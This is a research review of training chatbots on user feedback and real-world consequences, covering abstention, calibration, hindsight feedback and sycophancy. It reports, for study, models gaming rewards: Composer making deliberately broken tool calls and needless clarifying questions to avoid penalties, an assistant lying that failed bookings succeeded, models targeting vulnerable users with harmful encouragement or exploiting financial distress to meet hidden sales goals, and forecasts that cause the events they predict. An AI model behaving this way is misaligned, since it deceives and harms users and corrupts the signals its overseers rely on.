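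The figures for spoiled answers are convincing because the researchers had planted the errors. Even just telling the small model that the answer was wrong raised its repair rate from 49% to 60% on a subset of these cases. The real conversations are weaker evidence because the check measures whether the revision did what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisions had access to the user's complaint. A gap is therefore almost guaranteed. Humans also agreed poorly with the check on real data. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 on spoiled answers.

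Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revision and did no training. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but a complaint can improve the answer it refers to and still teach a model to answer other users badly. In their example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the right revision, but a model that learned to give one to everybody would be worse. A language model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to all users who might ask the same question, and the researchers excluded the rest. Liu and colleagues had no such filter, which may be part of why their models did worse on detailed requests.

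Some of Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests avoid the problem of biased judges. IFEval uses software to check whether a response follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro has an answer key. After training on logs selected because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B gained 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. After training on randomly chosen logs, it gained 0.6 on IFEval and lost 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. So real complaints probably contain something a model can learn from, but the measured effect on general ability is small.

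### Errors that users cannot see

ReSpect's players could correct the model because they knew the targets. Chatbot users often ask because they don't know the answer, so their corrections overrepresent visible errors, such as code that crashes.

A simple calculation shows how unseen errors move the threshold. Suppose a training system gives +1 when the user seems content, −1 when the user corrects the answer, and 0 for abstaining. Users are content with every right answer, and they notice a share *n* of wrong ones. An answer with a chance *p* of being right earns on average

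*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*n*),

which is above zero when

*p* > (2*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

If users notice every error, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, as it should be with equal stakes. If they notice 80% of errors, the threshold falls to 37.5%, and at 60% to about 17%. If they notice fewer than half, the model gets more reward by answering than by abstaining, even when it is certain to be wrong.

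WildReward's labels come close to this in one respect, because they count a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement. If the student who asked about PGGB had replied, "How do I choose the bandwidth?", the made-up expansion would probably have earned a 3 out of 4. Still, Peng and colleagues' larger reward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a factual response over a more polished one. The best of the eight conventional reward models in their comparison scored 62.8%. Evidently, enough users object to long, wrong answers for a reward model to learn from their objections.

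The heart emoji is less informative. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

Self-distillation has a subtler form of the problem. When users changed the subject, Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes saw a weak positive signal, particularly on tokens the model had been unsure of. So if a user moves on after the model guesses, training may make the model slightly more confident in that guess without any evidence that it was right.

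### Complaints about "I don't know"

None of the five methods deliberately rewards a justified "I don't know", and several would probably punish one. Suppose the chatbot had told the student that it did not recognise PGGB, and the student had replied, "Just give me your best guess." RLHI would treat this reply as a request to improve the answer, so its rewrite would contain a guess. Training would then favour the guess over the abstention unless the quality filter removed the pair. Self-distillation would make "I don't know" less likely. ReSpect would probably label the abstention negative and leave it out of training.

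On WildReward's scale, an abstention that the user complains about might count as explicitly rejected and get a rating of 1. An error that the user noticed and corrected would get 2, and one that the user believed could get 3. If abstentions usually drew such complaints, every guess would score higher than abstaining, and the confidence threshold for answering would be zero.

There is better evidence about refusals on safety grounds, which users also dislike. Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering its training data hardly helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

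Peng and colleagues used a language model to find complaints about correct refusals, and fixed the labels. There were only about 572 of these among 186,000, but they had a very large effect on the smaller reward model.

| Training labels | Prefers refusing a harmful request | Prefers answering a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

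The corrections made the reward model far more favourable to refusals, including some it should have rejected. The average of the two columns still rose from 63% to 81%, so the change was worthwhile. Since a few hundred labels were enough to cause such a large shift, a developer who trains on logs should check both for needless refusals and for answers that should have been refusals.

The same repair would be much harder for "I don't know" responses. A checker can usually tell from the request whether a safety refusal was right, but after an abstention the log has no answer to examine. Refusals of any kind also made up less than 3% of responses in Liu and colleagues' logs, and they were about as common among responses followed by praise as among those followed by complaints.

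None of the five papers reports whether its trained chatbot became better calibrated, or what its selective risk was at a given coverage. As indirect evidence, Han and colleagues report in RLUF that their chatbots ended responses with a question about half as often as before. But they counted offers of further help as well as real requests for information, so this doesn't show how often the chatbots asked for clarification when unsure.

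Peng and colleagues measured the reward model's calibration. When it chose between two responses, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, an established reward model. Peng and colleagues' model was 87% accurate on the half of the pairs with the largest score differences. A reward model that abstains when scores are close could pass those pairs to a person or a stronger model.

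Peng and colleagues also suggest applying a single cutoff to WildReward's score to withhold unacceptable responses. This would work like the selector that Terven and colleagues trained on graded answers, except that it would predict whether users will be satisfied. WildReward was better than conventional reward models at ranking 948 responses by whether users had reacted well or badly, but Peng and colleagues did not test the cutoff. The cutoff would presumably catch errors that users complain about but miss those they believe.

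### Asking users for clearer feedback

Developers can also get better labels by asking for them. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) collaborated with eBay to study feedback tools. They inspected 40 products with generative AI and found that eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. The others nearly always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail.

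In one study, 24 eBay staff assessed existing tools, and researchers watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Users readily gave unhelpful responses a thumbs down, but some looked for another way to report serious problems because they thought a thumb was only a vote. They also disagreed about whether a thumb applied to the latest output or to the whole feature. A developer who attaches each thumb to the preceding answer will therefore mislabel some answers. This matters because companies train on this data, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

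Most participants liked a short list of preset reasons, and several thought that a preset combined with a written comment was most likely to be useful. The existing lists always covered output quality, such as accuracy, relevance and tone. To learn about abstention, a developer could add "It should have said it wasn't sure" and "It could have answered this". These options would separate two complaints that a thumbs-down combines, though only users who had found the error would choose the first.

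## Approval in the moment and results afterwards

A user who clicks thumbs up or down right after reading an answer is rating how good it seems. At that point, the user has not yet bought the television the chatbot recommended, and the student has not yet shown the PGGB slide to a supervisor. If people prefer a confident guess to an honest "I don't know" until they discover that the guess was wrong, training on immediate approval will teach a model to guess.

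### Satisfaction with wrong answers and refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions each, with prewritten AI responses. Some responses were true, and others were false but written in a similar style. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals, and some groups saw a short reason with each refusal. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

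Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated false answers about 0.8 points lower than true ones for accuracy, so they had not simply mistaken them for true. The group that saw no refusals saw equal numbers of true and false answers, and its satisfaction averaged 3.38. The gap in satisfaction between true and false answers was about 0.75 points, so true answers must have averaged about 3.8 and false ones about 3.0. Unexplained refusals averaged 1.2. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 for participants who saw two refusals, but made no significant difference for those who saw four.

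Suppose a developer used these ratings as rewards. Answering would then beat even a well-explained refusal whenever

*p* × 3.8 + (1 − *p*) × 3.0 > 1.9,

which is true for every *p* from 0 to 1. The model would earn most by answering everything, including questions it was certain to get wrong. That is a worse incentive than the one Kalai and colleagues criticise in graded tests, where a certain error and an abstention at least score the same.

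Participants had nothing at stake, however, and the experiment did not show them which answers were false as they went along. Their overall ratings of the system also did not differ significantly between groups, however often it refused. A single rating at the end of a session might therefore penalise abstention much less than a rating on every response. But it would not reward good judgement about when to abstain, because participants thought answers from a system that sometimes refused were no more accurate than those from one that never did.

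### Hedges and clarifying questions

A hedged answer gives the user both a usable answer and a warning, but researchers disagree about how much people heed the warning. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model's answers and their reliance on them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on answers whether or not the wording signalled certainty. When they prompted models to express confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong, which gives readers little reason to pay attention to the wording.

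Users seem to prefer clarifying questions to refusals. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each participant received one sound answer and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

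| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The participants who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt that it understood them better. They had some reason to accept more of its answers, which matched the preferences they had just stated, while the other group received answers based on randomly chosen preferences. But acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for sound answers and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions hardly helped people tell the two apart.

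The questions seem to have distracted participants from errors. When the assistant asked about the part of the decision that contained the mistake, participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. A model trained on whether people accept its answers could therefore learn to ask questions because they make people less critical, whether or not it needs the information.

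### Trust after a confident error

People do penalise confident errors when they find out about them. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then saw the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

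One group saw the AI give five wrong answers in a row, on questions 11 to 15, with confidence between 70% and 100%. The AI's confidence was reliable before and after that. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw the run of errors. It was also worse at judging whether the AI was right, with 78% accuracy compared with 89% in the control group.

The researchers varied how many confident errors people saw in a row. A single error had no statistically clear effect on bets, but after five, trust was slow to return. From the 41st question onwards, people who had seen five errors judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group (90% against 92%), but they still bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with the control group's 6.8.

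Understated confidence reduced users' trust less than confident errors did, but it reduced their earnings almost as much. A third group saw five right answers to which the AI gave only 10–40% confidence. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but they later earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for that group and 5.2 cents for the control group. Users who forgive a model for being too cautious may still get worse results because of it, so their approval won't correct the problem.

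Loss of trust is also a poor training label. Users who lose trust ignore later answers, many of which are right, and a developer would have to trace this back through the interaction log to an error several conversations earlier. In most real use, nobody reveals the results, so users may never lose trust.

### From approval to reward

Reward models trained on people's preferences can pass on a preference for confidence to the language models they are used to train. Zhou and colleagues found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty in the preference data developers use for training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher scores, even when people had rejected the answer. Reinforcement learning with such a reward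 model raises a language model's stated confidence without changing its knowledge.

People also reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted them more and said they were more likely to use the system again. They were also more convinced that they had been right in a conflict and less inclined to repair the relationship.

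OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

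Before release, offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, gave generally positive results, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

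The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI also judged them by users' approval, using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users' approval is not an independent check on a model that has learned to please them in the moment. User feedback did help expose the fault after the full release, but by then it included complaints about the model's general behaviour as well as ratings of single responses.

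The episode is good evidence that approval can look healthy while a model gets worse, but much weaker evidence about abstention. OpenAI published no figures on whether the update made GPT-4o less calibrated, less willing to say "I don't know" or more often wrong. It also changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said in a shorter post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

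Users' long-term satisfaction can differ sharply from their first reaction. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or make personal decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up at the time would have labelled those drafts as successes.

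### Feedback with the benefit of hindsight

An obvious remedy is to use hindsight feedback, a rating given after the rater has seen how the decision turned out. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice is unethical, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the outcomes in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

Their argument depends on two estimates of how much a piece of advice is worth. The foresight value is the benefit that the user expects, given what the user believes after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts, without using the conversation to work out the facts. In symbols, with *U* for the benefit and *s* for the true state of the world,

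foresight value = E[*U*], with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs
hindsight value = E[*U*], with *s* drawn from the world model.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and buying a suitable one is worth 1 point and an unsuitable one −1. The listing does not give the resolution, but the assistant says it is 8K, and the customer becomes 95% sure. The foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If only 30% of such televisions are 8K, an accurate world model gives a hindsight value of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The assistant's claim raised the foresight value but did not change the hindsight value, so only immediate feedback rewards the claim.

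Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to test this. Each customer had one essential requirement and a choice of three products. The assistant could see a table of eight features for each product, some marked as unspecified, while the customer had to ask. The researchers scored the result as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

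A customer who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when another would have cost $800 scores 0.8. If only one product is available, the customer should buy it only when it is at least 50% likely to be suitable. Honestly telling the customer that the listing doesn't say is therefore valuable, because it can prevent a purchase that would score −1.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations and chose the better service, producing 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. Another 1,200 examples were for testing. In the "immediate" version, the customer chose straight after the conversation. In the "partial hindsight" version, the customer first found out whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers ran similar experiments with restaurant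 recommendations and advice on online courses.

Training on immediate feedback raised customers' satisfaction but worsened their results. With reinforcement learning on Llama-2-7B, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score for results fell to −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. With partial hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and the average score was +0.18.

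In one example, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films, and the cheapest one was listed without that information. The Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback said that it could play them, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight said that the feature was not specified and recommended the cheaper of the two suitable televisions. A developer would want an assistant to admit uncertainty like this, but Liang and colleagues do not report how often each assistant admitted that a feature was unspecified.

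They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, 100 per version. Participants chatted using prepared responses, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product was suitable. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
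|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants and slightly preferred the worse one. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, but the later differences are too large to dismiss as chance. The first row is encouraging because real people liked the more truthful assistant about as well as the other one, even before they knew the result.

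### Whether the simulator's errors matter

RLHS assumes that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues argue that if this holds, the assistant gains nothing by distorting the user's picture of the outcome, even if the simulator is inaccurate. A developer can help make the assumption true by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

That blocks one way the errors can affect training, but not another. The assistant's words influence which product the customer buys, and the simulator may be more wrong about some products than others. Suppose it treats 90% of televisions with unspecified resolution as 8K, when the true figure is 30%. Recommending one would then appear to be worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 points, although it is worth −0.40. An assistant trained on these outcomes would learn to recommend unspecified televisions, even without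 influencing the simulator directly. The simulator's accuracy still matters, especially in cases where the assistant should abstain.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator, the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. With it, the average score after reinforcement learning was +0.12, compared with +0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. The method evidently still worked when the simulator was moderately inaccurate. But the experiment varied the simulator's accuracy and did not test errors that favour a particular kind of recommendation.

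They also checked the simulated customer against people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, the majority preferred the same store as the model every time, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74%. The check also covered only the customer's choices, not the accuracy of the simulated outcomes, which are easy to get right in a shop where a table lists every feature. The results of medical or career advice would be much harder to simulate.

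In the human study of partial hindsight, people who bought nothing received no new information. They could not find out if the assistant had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product, so they had no reason to lower their second rating. This weakness matters for abstention because it is another case of one-sided feedback, where the decision not to buy hides the outcome. Liang and colleagues show a related failure, in which an assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable one, without mentioning a suitable one for $770. The customer scored 0.81 and never learned about the better offer. A version they call oracle hindsight reveals the facts about every option, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in real use.

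Hindsight also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues proved that if the benefits of each later step count for a fraction γ of those of the step before, stopping after *N* steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min)/(1 − γ),

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 10 steps could leave an error of 3.1 points out of a possible 10, while stopping after 50 could leave less than 0.05. A purchase reveals most of its consequences quickly, but bad financial advice may look good for years.

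The researchers also tested whether training in the shop changed the models' behaviour elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the hindsight-trained model was more accurate than the one trained on immediate feedback. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight. On HaluEval's question-answering task, which asks a model to identify hallucinated answers, the figures were 57%, 50% and 58%, so hindsight training mainly avoided the drop caused by immediate feedback. Their version of TruthfulQA offers one true and one false answer, so it cannot show whether a model has learned to abstain when it doesn't know.

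### Scoring a text by what its readers believe

A developer can test whether an answer leaves users with accurate beliefs, instead of simulating what happens to them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The definition covers paragraphs with many claims, and phrases such as "I think" and "possibly" as well as percentages.

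The reward is the log of the probability the reader assigns to the right answer. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of condition A, 30% of B and 10% of C, and a doctor reads a model's note before making a forecast.

| What the note says | Doctor's forecast for A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The honest probabilities | 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 33%, 33%, 33% | −1.10 |
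| "It is A" | 96%, 2%, 2% | −1.59 |

When a model is unsure of a diagnosis, abstaining is better than answering with false confidence, but honestly reporting how likely each diagnosis is would be better still. The doctor can then apply a threshold that suits the stakes, perhaps starting a harmless treatment at once but ordering another test before a dangerous one. The model does not need an estimate of the harm an error would cause, which approval ratings measure badly.

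Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B to express its confidence in words. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model summarise them, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs made the same claim, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. They trained Llama on these summaries and then used reinforcement learning with the log reward.

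Having people read every paragraph would have been too slow, so a surrogate reader replaced them during training. The surrogate used one model to extract the possible answers from the text and another to give each a probability. Any answer not in the text got a probability of zero. The surrogate would penalize a bare "I don't know" far more than the doctor in the table does, because there would be no possible answers to extract. This training teaches a model to hedge between possible answers and leaves another system to decide when to abstain completely.

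The trained model was significantly better calibrated than a version trained directly for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. On trivia questions, this was true for both human and simulated readers. The improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions with simulated readers, and to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy in the biographies to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right but less useful.

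Band and colleagues told the method's human readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. Ordinary users may not read so carefully, and if they rely on an answer regardless of its wording, as Zhou and colleagues found, calibrated wording will not protect them. Band and colleagues also based the reward on an answer key for trivia questions, because tracing real decisions and their results back to a model is difficult. Resolved events could supply the right answers instead, which would make the method a way of learning from deployment.

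Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence in a sentence as the range of probabilities that different readers might take from it. The system estimates this range, corrects its average using examples of right and wrong answers, and looks up hedges that convey the corrected confidence. Another model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. Across five families of language models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the correction.

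The system does not learn from readers' decisions, and it uses language models instead of readers to estimate how confident a sentence sounds. But it leaves the answering model unchanged, and its correction has only two adjustable numbers. A developer could refit those numbers from a modest sample of checked answers whenever the model or its users' questions changed.

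## How models game the consequences they are trained on

Learning from consequences works only if the model has to improve its answers to improve the recorded consequences. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the developer wanted it to encourage. A deployed model can do this by affecting whether a case gets a score, what the user sees, which users get different treatment, or how the event itself turns out.

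### Avoiding a score

Besides its Tab model, Cursor trains Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains it on live use. Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version. The training system turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

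In a live randomised trial of Composer 1.5, this training raised the measure of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

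Both tricks are forms of abstention. The table uses invented rewards to show why they work. Dropping an example leaves the model unchanged, as a reward of 0 would in a simple policy gradient.

| Action | Reward | Average on a hard task (20% chance of success) | Average on a routine task (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | +1 if the user keeps it, −1 if not | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Edit | 0 if the user keeps it, −1 if not | −0.8 | −0.1 |
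| Broken tool call | Dropped | 0 | 0 |
| Broken tool call | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the rewards in the first row, the abstention threshold is 50%, so the model should abstain on the hard task. But if it abstains by making a broken tool call, the user sees a malfunction instead of a warning. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the table, that makes a broken call worse than a poor attempt. The model then needs another way to abstain. If "I can't do this reliably" also scored −1, the model would do best to attempt everything.

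The clarifying questions were harder to fix, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that meant "the incentive never reverses", and say that editing would have fallen steeply without a fix. They don't describe the quirk, but the rewards in the second row of the table would have this effect. If bad edits lose points and good edits earn nothing, asking a question scores better on average than editing, even when the edit has a 90% chance of success. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward.

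One possible fix is to subtract a small penalty for each question and score the edit that follows, so that the model would ask only when the answer helps. Suppose the penalty is 0.1. If the user's reply raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, the expected score for asking is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, compared with −0.2 for editing immediately. If the task is hard but already clear, and the chance stays at 20%, the expected score is −0.7 for asking and −0.6 for editing immediately.

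Measures like those in Cursor's trial could miss this kind of dodge. Suppose a model gets 600 routine tasks and 400 hard ones, with the chances of success in the table. If it edits every time, users keep 620 of 1,000 edits, or 62%. If it asks questions on all the hard tasks and never edits, users keep 540 of 600 edits, or 90%. Users also have fewer bad edits to complain about, although 80 fewer tasks get done. As with selective risk, the developer has to look at coverage too.

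### Hiding a failure

Composer's tricks kept failures out of the training data. A model can also fail and still get a good score because the user never finds out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users. They used KTO to repeatedly train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on its best- and worst-rated conversations.

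In one setting, a simulated user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. If the model mentioned the error, the user tended to rate it badly, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

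Honestly reporting the error is close to abstaining, because the model admits that it couldn't do what the user asked. Ratings given before the user arrived at the airport penalised that admission and rewarded the lie.

Williams and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Across several settings, four versions of the filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

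These experiments show what models can learn from a reward, but not how often they learn it in real products. The researchers wrote the prompts for the simulated users and chose situations in which they expected trouble. But they got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model.

### Treating some users differently

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so in another setting, which resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

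Being rare doesn't protect such users, because a model that can identify them can treat them differently without losing reward from the other 98%. But real users rarely reveal what kind of feedback they will give. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model can't tell users apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

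For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation, the model became 3 to 4 points more likely to tell a poster at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Without such users, that rate stayed at about its original 34%. The model could still tell which posters were at fault at least as well as before, so it had lowered its threshold for taking the poster's side without losing the ability to judge. Asking for honesty hardly helped, since across six training runs, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points when they didn't.

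When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted users who wanted validation, as Williams and colleagues had found. It endorsed these users at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Both studies used simulated users, and the second used one main model, but together they suggest how training on users' reactions might affect abstention.

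Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1, while 20% of users score "I don't know" as −1 and the rest score it as 0. If the model can't tell these users apart, abstaining averages −0.2. Answering averages 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance that the answer is right, so the confidence needed to answer falls from 50% to 40% for everyone, including users who would rather hear "I don't know". If the model can tell them apart, it scores best by keeping the 50% threshold for most users and always guessing for the 20%. A developer who saw only the average abstention rate couldn't distinguish the two cases.

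Current models can already use personal details against a user without being trained to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with hidden sales goals. In one case, an airline customer who said that money was extremely tight had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it. Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goals, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The study tested instructions rather than training, but its results mean that most models wouldn't have to learn the technique from scratch if they were rewarded for sales or satisfaction.

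### Changing the outcome

When the booking assistant discouraged people from travelling, it changed what happened as well as what they knew. Forecasts can do this too. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts how likely a bank is to suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a high forecast makes a run more likely. Researchers call a prediction that affects its own outcome performative.

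Let *q* be the published forecast and *f*(*q*) the chance of a run once readers have seen it. In the simplest case,

*f*(*q*) = *p*\* + α(*q* − *p*\*).

Here α measures how strongly the forecast affects the event, and *p*\* is the fixed point, the one forecast that remains accurate after publication. Suppose *p*\* is 60% and α is 0.5. If the AI forecasts 60%, the chance of a run is 60%. If it forecasts 100%, the chance rises to 80%.

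The average Brier score is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*q* − *f*)², and lower is better. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second penalises an inaccurate forecast.

| Forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
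| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This overstates the probability by 20 percentage points, but it makes the event so much more predictable that the score improves. A proper scoring rule normally rewards honesty because the forecaster can't affect how predictable the event is, but here it rewards the AI for causing bank runs.

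The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If α is 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is 63%, and the chance of a run rises only to 61%. Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that, for the Brier score and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most α/2.

Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that, in its model of two-outcome forecasts, no strictly proper rule makes honesty exactly optimal unless the true chance is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues designed rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the developer likes, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability, which makes them impractical. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

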